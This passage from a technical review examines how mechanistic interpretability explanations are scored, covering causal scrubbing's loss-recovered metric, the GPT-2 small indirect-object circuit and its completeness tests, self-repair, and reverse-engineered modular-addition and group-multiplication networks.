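This beats 0.573 and corresponds to a score of about 18%. A rescaling that also used the differences in the model's confidence might do better. So the defence is right that the explanation preserves information about which strings are balanced. But 18% is far below 72%, and reaching it requires an extra step that changes the model's outputs.

Tao Lin, who had written the software for the experiments, replied in the same thread (the reply also appears in *All of Tao Lin's Comments + Replies*). Lin accepted that researchers might sometimes evaluate models in ways that make the models do worse than a rock, but said they shouldn't expect anyone else to care about the numbers "without very extensive justification", including adversarial tests.

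In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the Redwood researchers justify the shuffled reference by explaining that they want to know why the model makes its guesses. Someone with no idea why would have to treat the model's outputs as unrelated to its inputs, which is what shuffling does. This is a sensible zero for comparing hypotheses about one model, but a poor one for telling an outsider how much anyone understands, because most people who read "72% recovered" will assume that 0% means having no information about the string.

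One of the researchers came to a similar view some months later. They wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" means, and gave Lin some of the credit for pressing the point. They now preferred to judge an explanation by whether it helps with a further task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model, and to use the score only as a target when searching for explanations.

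### How a false hypothesis can pass

A low score at least indicates that something is missing, but a high score can mislead because some false hypotheses pass. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, using small synthetic programs whose workings they knew in advance.

The method did well in the first experiment, which used a program that added four digits in a fixed order. Each of the 24 hypotheses specified a different order. Hypotheses equivalent to the true order had a loss of about zero, and the loss increased with the number of incorrect steps in the hypothesis.

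The problem first arose with programs that make mistakes. One such program is supposed to sum a list of numbers whose last element is +1 or −1 with equal probability, but its answer is always 2 too high, so its average absolute error is 2. The false hypothesis that the program ignores the last element allows causal scrubbing to replace that element with the last element of another random list, which gives four equally likely combinations of original and replacement values.

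| Real last element | Replacement | Output minus correct answer | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | +2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | +4 | 4 |

The average error is still 2. With random labels it is 6, so the hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%, even though the program uses the last element. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation, because the swaps reduce the error on some inputs and increase it on others, leaving the average unchanged.

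Scheurer and colleagues' other example of cancellation is less convincing. The program returns the first of two bits, the hypothesis claims that it returns the second, and the correct answer is whether the bits differ. Both the intact and the scrubbed program have an error of about 0.5, which they count as full recovery. But random labels also give an error of 0.5, so the formula for loss recovered divides zero by zero.

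Helpful swaps can offset harmful ones only if the model has room to improve. The parentheses classifier's loss is already 0.0003 and can't go below zero, so such offsetting can hardly have affected its score, and any problem with the 72% has another cause. A language model gets many tokens wrong, which leaves much more room for offsetting, so a high score on ordinary text deserves more suspicion.

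A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a game in which a model must either name the last bit of a number's hash (a scrambled code computed from the number) or decline to answer. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Declining earns nothing. A model that can't compute hashes does best by guessing in easy rounds and declining in hard ones, which earns an average of 0.25 points per round if both kinds are equally common.

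Under the false hypothesis that the model outputs the correct answer in hard rounds, causal scrubbing swaps each hard round for another round that has the same output according to the hypothesis. Half the time this is another hard round, and the model declines. The other half, it is an easy round in which the model happened to guess the bit that is correct for the hard round, which earns 10 points. Hard rounds now average 5 points and easy rounds 0.25, or about 2.6 overall. The model has learned nothing about hashes, but selecting the swaps with the correct answers leaked those answers into the output.

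The researchers made hypothesis D more specific by splitting the input to head 2.1 at each position into several pieces and drawing each piece from a different string. A more specific hypothesis should normally score lower, but the score rose from 77% to 84%. The researchers did not trust the gain, because a string that passes the horizon test at some position can still carry a faint signal of "unbalanced" there, and mixing pieces from several strings removes that signal.

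Vague hypotheses can pass too. In another of Scheurer and colleagues' examples, a program decides whether 1/x is less than 1/y for two positive numbers, and the hypothesis is that it decides whether x is greater than y. The two always agree, so the hypothesis scores perfectly, although the program never compares x and y directly. The score supports the hypothesis as a description of what the program computes, but not of the steps it takes. The account of the parentheses model has the same limitation, since it doesn't specify how the MLPs turn shares into yes-or-no answers.

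### Proposed remedies

Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual examples, which Redwood had also begun to do. In the program that adds 2 too many, the loss changes by 2 on half the examples, so the average absolute change is 1, which reveals the cancellation. The check can still miss a swap that turns an overestimate of 2 into an underestimate of 2, because the absolute error is the same.

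Another option is to pick the most damaging swaps that a hypothesis permits instead of random ones. If every replacement in the same program is +1, the error is 2 when the real element is +1 and 4 when it is −1. The average error rises to 3, and the hypothesis fails. One drawback, raised in the discussion under the paper, is that a worst case probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. Researchers need that information to improve an explanation step by step.

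Several commenters wanted to drop the correct answers and measure how far the scrubbed model's outputs are from the intact model's. In the running example, they differ by 2 half the time. A Redwood researcher repeated the objection that this would mean explaining the model's noise as well. The reply was that parts with no net effect on the test data may matter a lot on other data, so a measure that overlooks them is risky for predicting how the model will do there. This reply seems stronger when the explanation has to hold beyond the test data. But an explanation may be incomplete even when the outputs are identical, because the omitted parts can cancel each other out.

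The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proposes letting an opponent add detail to a hypothesis. If some true detail changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. In the parentheses case, the opponent could insist on drawing all the pieces at a position from the same string, and the suspicious 84% would go back to 77%. The researchers credit much of this idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. They had not worked out how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model into incompatible parts, and they suspected that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation.

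## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood and the University of California, Berkeley tried to explain how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, identifies indirect objects. They traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads that reached 87% of the full model's score by itself, but the circuit failed a harder test that they devised afterwards.

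### The task and the heads

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one.

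GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical prompt. It ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names. The logit difference doesn't take those words into account, so the circuit has to explain only how the model selects between Mary and John, not why it predicts a name at all.

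A simple algorithm solves the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that seven groups of heads carry out something like this algorithm.

| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
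| Duplicate Token Heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction Heads | 4 | Send a similar signal, using what the Previous Token Heads recorded |
| S-Inhibition Heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover Heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the last word and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
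| Backup Name Mover Heads | 8 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, runs the model on an IOI prompt but replaces what one head sends to one later part of the model with what the head would have sent on a prompt with three unrelated names. If the logit difference falls, the connection matters.

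The researchers also checked what the heads do. The Name Movers put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. When they simulated a Name Mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-Inhibition Heads turned out to send two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, so that each signal could be correct or reversed, and the name signal could also be unrelated to the prompt. The resulting logit difference was roughly

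2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

where a correct signal counts as 1, a reversed one as −1 and an unrelated name as 0. With both signals reversed, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. This is much more specific than a list of important heads. It predicts the outcome of six different interventions with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference.

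### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Here M is the full model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. To compute F(C), they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that use the same template but three unrelated names.

The gap |F(M) − F(C)| measures faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit's performance matches the model's when nothing else is removed. A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit.

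**Completeness** asks whether the two still perform alike after the same heads are gone from both. For any subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

A complete circuit has a small score for every possible K, so the worst subset decides the result.

The **minimality** criterion tests whether every head in the circuit is needed. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing both v and K changes performance noticeably compared with removing K alone.

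Suppose a model has two heads, A and B. Either one alone is enough to produce a logit difference of 3, and both together produce no more than that.

| Circuit | Removed from both | Circuit's score | Model's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A only | A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B | nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

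The circuit with only head A is perfectly faithful, but it omits head B, which is half of the mechanism. Removing A from both the circuit and the model reveals the omission, because the circuit has nothing left while the model still works using B. The circuit with both heads passes every test, including minimality. Removing A alone changes nothing, but removing it after B does, so a minimality test has to measure each head's effect when other heads have been removed too.

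On the faithfulness test, the logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56 for the full model and 3.10 for the IOI circuit. The gap of 0.46 is 13% of the model's score, which leaves the 87% reported for the circuit. A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, while 3.10 makes it about 22 times as likely.

Checking completeness on every subset of the circuit's 26 heads is impractical because there are about 67 million subsets. The researchers tried random subsets and then whole groups, such as all the Name Movers, and every gap was small. They then searched for bad subsets by adding one head at a time, choosing heads that made the gap large, and found a gap of 3.09. By coincidence, this is also 87% of the model's normal logit difference, but here the percentage measures the circuit's failure. A gap that large would arise if the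 model still strongly preferred the right name while the circuit had almost no preference. Because the search covered only a tiny share of the subsets, the largest gap could be even bigger.

Every head passed the minimality test, although some barely passed, with an effect of about 1% of the normal logit difference. The test considers only the size of an effect, not its direction, so one of the Name Movers passed even though removing it, after the other two, raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

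Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the Negative Name Movers and a few others. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so anyone who looked only at faithfulness would have had no reason to add the other 13 heads. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads quickly showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, and the full circuit did much better on those tests. But the search for bad subsets found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

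How much this failure counts against the circuit is debatable. The bad subsets mix heads from several groups and suggest no obvious missing piece, and a determined search will find some weakness in most approximate explanations. But completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task, so a single bad subset is enough to refute it. The circuit is a good account of which heads contribute most to the task on these prompts, though it is a poor guide to what happens when someone removes several of them at once.

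### What the researchers claimed and what others repeat

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation was incomplete. They wrote that the circuit "completes the bulk of this task" but "fails to pass the most challenging tests", and said in the abstract that their criteria pointed to remaining gaps. They also listed several things they didn't understand, including why the S-Inhibition Heads attend where they do and what the MLPs contribute.

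The MLPs are a large omission. The researchers left all of them running in every test of the circuit, so the 87% is the score of 26 heads plus every MLP in the model. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. The circuit may also sound smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues gave its size as 1.1% of head and token-position pairs, but its 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads.

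The researchers used the explanation to design prompts meant to mislead the model. Since the model detects repeated names, they repeated the correct name too, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one about the gift. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that the account gets the role of repetition right, but the researchers admitted that people could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-Inhibition Heads attended to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis didn't cover.

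Short retellings tend to leave all this out. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) introduces the circuit through two of its seven groups, with Name Movers responsible for the right answer and S-Inhibition Heads for suppressing the wrong one, which is reasonable for a paragraph of background. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a worse version written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. GPT-5 called the circuit "compact", gave it three main pieces and credited it to Anthropic. It also wrote that the S-Inhibition Heads suppress the logit of the repeated name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that these heads change where the Name Movers attend.

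### Backup heads and self-repair

The researchers discovered the backup heads when they checked whether they had missed any Name Movers. They ablated all three known Name Movers together and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now supplied most of the logit difference.

"Interpretability in the Wild" adds eight backup heads to the circuit, using a cut-off it describes as arbitrary. Only four behave much like ordinary Name Movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two attend mainly to the wrong one. The backup heads also account for only part of the recovery after the Name Movers are knocked out. The rest comes from the Negative Name Movers, which reduce their opposition to the correct name, and one of them starts to favor it.

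Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so discourages reliance on any one part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used prompts that the model had to complete with a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They ablated a whole layer of attention heads and measured how much each later layer then contributed directly to the top answer. In the examples they show, one later attention layer contributed more and partly made up for the loss. A model can therefore develop backups without dropout, though dropout may still have encouraged them in GPT-2.

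McGrath and colleagues also saw late MLP layers suppressing the top answer. When an ablation weakened that answer, these layers suppressed it less, much as the Negative Name Movers did, so some of the apparent repair is reduced suppression. Later research on GPT-2 traced part of the IOI backup effect to a similar mechanism called copy suppression, in which a head lowers the probability of a word that the model is already about to repeat from earlier in the text. Without the Name Movers, that prediction is weaker, so the head suppresses it less.

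Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text and removed single heads instead of whole layers. They compared how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct next token with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

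A transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes its logits, and this may account for 30% of the repair, independently of the backups. Removing a head whose output aligns with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. This can make up for part of the loss even if no other component changes what it does.

Self-repair makes it harder to choose an ablation method. Chan and colleagues had recommended resampling partly because it wouldn't trigger a backup that activates when a component outputs nothing, but both studies of self-repair used resampling and still found repair. In these models, a small drop in performance after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated part was unimportant.

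It also raises the question of whether an explanation should include the backups. On an ordinary prompt the Name Movers are intact and the backups contribute little, so a circuit that omits the backups could describe fairly well how the model normally produces "Mary". But someone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing the model has to account for the backups, because they would take over if the edit disabled only the Name Movers.

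### AND, OR and ADDER gates

The example with heads A and B is an OR gate, since the output needs only one of the two inputs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard circuit-finding methods are bad at detecting OR gates. The paper describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums them.

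Researchers can look for important connections in two ways. Noising runs the model on a normal prompt and corrupts one connection by giving it the value it has on an altered prompt. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and restores one connection to its value on the normal prompt. In both cases, researchers keep the connection if the output changes.

| Gate | Clean run | One input corrupted | Corrupted run | One input restored |
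|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising misses the OR gate because the other input keeps the output at 1. Denoising misses the AND gate because restoring one input doesn't change the output while the other is still corrupted. Both methods detect the ADDER gate.

Some methods find part of an OR gate. A search that removes connections one at a time discards the first input it tests, because the output doesn't change, and then keeps the second, because the output now depends on it. The input it keeps depends on the search order, which helps explain why the same method can return different circuits for the same task. Methods that estimate the effect of every connection from a single calculation, without removing anything, can miss both inputs.

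Asking for a small circuit makes the problem worse. The smallest circuit that is fully faithful contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. A method that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard the other OR inputs even if it has found them.

Most methods use noising. Chen and colleagues propose using both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. They tried this with three search methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI and two other tasks, and compared circuits with the same number of connections, from 100 to 5,000. Removing the combined circuit did clearly more damage than removing a circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuit had captured more of the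 alternative paths. The combined circuits also varied less between repeated runs. In the IOI task, OR gates almost always joined heads that do the same job, while AND gates usually joined heads with different jobs.

However, faithfulness hardly changed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show their circuits are better than existing ones. Their theory predicts little change, because the extra inputs to OR gates add nothing to performance when the rest of the circuit is intact.

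Their measure of completeness is weaker than the original. They remove the whole circuit from the model and see how badly the model does, which is roughly the same as testing only the subset K that contains the entire circuit. A circuit could do well on that test and still fail on a subset like those Wang and colleagues found. The proportions of connections labelled AND, OR and ADDER also depend on the search method, not just on GPT-2. One method found about equal numbers of the three, while another found far more ADDERs.

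Backup heads don't fit the OR gate model perfectly either, because both inputs to an OR gate carry the signal on a normal prompt. A backup head mostly starts to carry it after the Name Movers are removed. Its output on the clean run therefore contains little of the answer, and restoring that output in a corrupted run would probably have little effect. Combining noising and denoising should find components that work in parallel, but it may still miss a backup head that contributes little until the Name Movers are removed.

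### How stable is the 87%?

Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts. They also found that the average result depends on details of the test.

Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of connections between particular heads, but they measured its faithfulness by keeping or ablating whole heads. That test also lets the 26 heads influence one another through connections outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues repeated the test but ablated every connection outside the circuit instead. They found a median faithfulness well over 100%, whereas the original procedure had given 87%. This worried them because ablating connections most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

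Other choices also changed the result. Replacing average activations with activations from another prompt lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of only the positions outside the circuit. The score was higher when the first two names appeared in one order than in the other. The original paper isn't entirely consistent either, since a table in its appendix appears to give the whole circuit a logit difference of 2.62, or 74% of the model's, instead of 3.10.

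The order of the arithmetic also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then calculated the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging the percentages gives a much higher figure. Here is an invented example with two prompts.

| | Model | Circuit | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 200% |
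| Average, then percentage | 2.25 | 2.0 | 89% |
| Percentage, then average | | | 137.5% |

On the second prompt the model has almost no preference, so a small absolute error becomes a huge percentage. Miller and colleagues found that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Averaging across prompts before computing the percentage avoids this problem.

### When faithfulness is above 1

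A faithfulness above 1, or 100%, means that the circuit produces a larger logit difference in favor of the correct answer than the full model does, usually because the circuit omits components that reduce this difference. For example, removing the two Negative Name Movers from the IOI circuit makes it a less complete account of the model, but raises its logit difference to 4.07, which is 114% of the full model's.

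Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, report a much more extreme case. They studied garden path sentences, which lead readers towards one grammatical structure and then turn out to have another. For instance, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. They also used sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can end there with a full stop or continue with "was", which again makes the final noun phrase the subject of a new clause.

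Hanna and Mueller built their circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of attention heads, keeping every feature whose estimated effect on the choice between the two continuations exceeded a threshold. To measure faithfulness, they took the circuit's gain in logit difference over an empty circuit, which has all features set to zero, and divided it by the full model's gain over the same empty circuit.

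| Model | Sentence type | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | "signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Pythia-70m | "knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-2-2b | "knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |

The 0.07 means that the circuit reproduces 7% of the full model's preference, once the empty circuit's preference is subtracted. The 3.48 can't be read as coverage. Hanna and Mueller think it probably means they missed many important features on the opposing side. Suppose some features push towards one continuation with a total strength of 5 and others push back with a total strength of 4. The model's net preference is 1. A circuit that contains 4.5 of the 5 but only 1 of the 4 has a net preference of 3.5, so its faithfulness is 3.5.

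A circuit can also get a perfect score if its omissions cancel out. For example, a circuit with 3 of the 5 and 2 of the 4 has a faithfulness of 1.0. A score above 1 at least clearly shows that something is missing.

Hanna and Mueller's averaging method may also have contributed to the 3.48. They calculated the ratio for each sentence before averaging, the same order that inflated the IOI scores. They had only 24 sentences of each type, so a few on which the full model barely differs from the empty circuit could have raised the average considerably. The low scores also make the circuits look somewhat better than they are, because the test included all features in the earliest layers (one layer and the embeddings in Pythia, three layers in Gemma) whether or not the circuit contained them.

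When Hanna and Mueller lowered the threshold, the value fell slowly and unevenly from 3.48 towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma. People would have had to label all of these by hand, because automatic labelling handled grammatical features poorly. Hanna and Mueller therefore stopped at the smaller circuits and wrote that they could not claim to have annotated the full mechanism.

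They could still test whether the labelled features affect the model's choice. In Pythia, they switched on features that detect grammatical subjects, switched off those that detect objects, and made a similar change to features that mark the ends of clauses. This reversed the model's preference on the "signed the bill" sentences, and the opposite kind of intervention reversed it on the "knew the song" sentences. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. The reversals held on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type, so the labelled features substantially affect the choice even though the circuits' scores were 3.48 and 0.20.

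## Small networks described as fully reverse-engineered

The strongest claims to completeness are about small networks trained on a single mathematical task. These networks have one layer and a limited number of possible inputs, so researchers can check the network's answer to every one. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, wrote that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm" that such networks learn for adding numbers. Their description of the algorithm has held up well, but it didn't explain how the network carries out the central step, and other researchers soon found similar networks that use a different algorithm.

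### Addition on a circle

The main network in the study adds two numbers modulo 113, outputting the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. It has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the training data it began to get the others right too, a delayed jump known as grokking.

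The network represents numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. A smaller version, working modulo 7, would add 4 and 5 by starting at 4 and moving five positions around the circle, past 6 and back through 0, to reach 2.

1. The embedding places each number n at an angle of n sevenths of a full turn. The number 4 becomes the point (−0.90, −0.43) and 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97), where the coordinates are the cosine and sine of the angle.
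2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two points using the identities

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

where w is 2π/7. The result is (−0.22, 0.97), which is the point for 2. This is the right answer, since 4 + 5 = 9 and 9 leaves a remainder of 2.

3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.
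4. The network does the same at several frequencies and adds up the scores. At frequency 2, for example, the numbers from 0 to 6 go round the circle twice, so w is 4π/7.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

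With one frequency, the correct answer scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. With two, the margin grows to 1.60, because the answers that score nearly as high at one frequency score poorly at the other. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a margin of only about 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

They gave four kinds of evidence.

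- The embeddings, attention weights, neuron activations and logits all rise and fall regularly as the inputs change. Only six frequencies have any real strength in the embeddings, and later parts of the network use five of them.
- Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, reproduce the matrix from neurons to logits almost exactly. Along these directions, the sines and cosines of a + b explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations.
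- Simple formulas in the sines and cosines of one frequency explain over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons.
- Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

The account specifies what the network computes at almost every stage, with formulas that could have failed to fit, which is far more than anyone has for the GPT-2 circuit that picks out indirect objects. It also helped to explain grokking. The researchers tracked how much the five frequencies contributed during training and found that the algorithm had started to take shape thousands of passes before the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped.

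A weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits, but its loss is about a fifth of the network's. Since the sum does the task better than the network, it leaves out something the network does, though probably just noise or leftover memorisation.

The network's loss is so small that reporting the percentage of loss recovered would hide almost any omission. Nanda and colleagues ignored the path by which information skips the MLP because zeroing it had no effect on accuracy. However, zeroing it nearly quadrupled the loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Measured against random guessing (a loss of about 4.73), the simplified network would still recover 99.99999% of the loss.

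### A second algorithm and an unexplained step

The identities in step 2 require the network to multiply one cosine by another. Its neurons can't do that directly, because each one adds up its inputs and applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Nanda and colleagues showed what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but not how hundreds of ReLUs compute that output from the input.

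Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, two of whom had worked on the original study, later summarised it in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) as strong evidence that the network performs "a completely understandable algorithm". A reader of that phrase, or of the original's "fully reverse engineer", would hardly guess that the MLP was still a black box. Strictly speaking, both phrases are claims about the algorithm, which someone can understand completely without knowing how a particular machine runs it.

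Zhong and colleagues found the second algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They trained networks whose attention heads give every token the same fixed weight, and these networks also place numbers on circles. But they then take the average of the two points, which is the midpoint of the line between them. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. The score for a candidate answer becomes

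|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the same as in the first algorithm (the "clock"). The weakness of this algorithm (the "pizza") is the first factor, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. In the modulo 7 example, this factor is 0.90 for 4 and 5 but only 0.22 for 0 and 3, which are nearly opposite each other, so frequency 1 contributes little when adding 0 and 3. At frequency 2, the factor for 0 and 3 is 0.90.

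The discovery doesn't refute the first account, which concerned networks with ordinary attention. But finding circles in a network trained on this task isn't enough to identify its algorithm. Networks trained on the task also differ in how many frequencies they use. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that one-layer MLPs use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

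Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. In their networks, which add modulo 59, nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. It applies its ReLU to a cosine wave with its own offset φ, and its output weights form another wave across the candidate answers, with an offset of almost exactly 2φ. The offsets are spread fairly evenly round the circle. Summing over the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one for each neuron. The exact area, for φ from −π to π, is

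∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

This works because cutting off the negative half of a wave leaves a series of bumps, which contain a component at twice the original frequency. The output weights pick out that component. (The factor of ⅔ is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect which answer wins.)

They also explained why the logits looked more like those of the clock than the pizza. For each main frequency, the networks also use a weaker one twice as high, which compensates for pairs on opposite sides of the circle.

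Zhong and colleagues had already checked that the MLP doubles the angle, but only by running every input. Yip and colleagues argue that a complete list of inputs and outputs provides no understanding of the MLP, because it is no shorter than what it describes. They instead calculated from the weights alone how far the rectangles might be from the true area. They report that this worst-case error is smaller than the area itself, which is a weak standard, but one that a list of outputs can't meet.

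They describe the MLP as the last black box in the modular addition models. However, their networks all have fixed attention and use the pizza algorithm. The network that Nanda and colleagues called fully reverse-engineered has an MLP that helps to multiply its inputs, so the new explanation doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Two research teams disagreed about how the same kind of network performs a harder task, group multiplication, with each team finding a different "algorithm". A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both.

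*A Toy Model of Universality* extended the idea of rotation. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the rearrangements. Assignments that can't be split into smaller ones are called irreducible representations. In the paper's account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer.

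Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), looked at the same model and task and proposed something closer to elimination. Take the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. One neuron receives inputs that cancel out whenever the combined rearrangement belongs to this set. When it doesn't, the neuron can fire and raise the logits of all the answers outside the set. Other neurons do the same for other sets, and together they narrow down the answer. (Sets of this kind are called cosets.)

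Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts described individual neurons correctly but did not explain how the neurons work together. The matrix account left the ReLUs as a black box, as did the original account of modular addition. The coset account was not specific enough. It specified when a neuron's inputs cancel, for example, but many different weights would satisfy that condition, and some would give wrong answers.

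The missing structure was a small set of vectors. In one common case there are five of them, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the matrix for any rearrangement simply shuffles them among themselves. The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, which makes 25 in this case. Together they compute

score for z = −Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ × ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

Here b and b′ run over all the pairs, a is a fixed vector and ρ gives the matrix for a rearrangement. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the rearrangement that moves nothing, so its matrix leaves b′ unchanged. The product of b and b′ is then largest when they are the same vector, but those pairs add nothing to the sum because the ReLU of zero is zero. The sum is therefore low, and the minus sign turns it into a high score.

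The formula implies that the score depends only on how z differs from the right answer, for any inputs x and y. It also explains why networks learn one of the representations much more often than another with the same number of dimensions, which had puzzled readers of the matrix account. The common one needs only five vectors, and so 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

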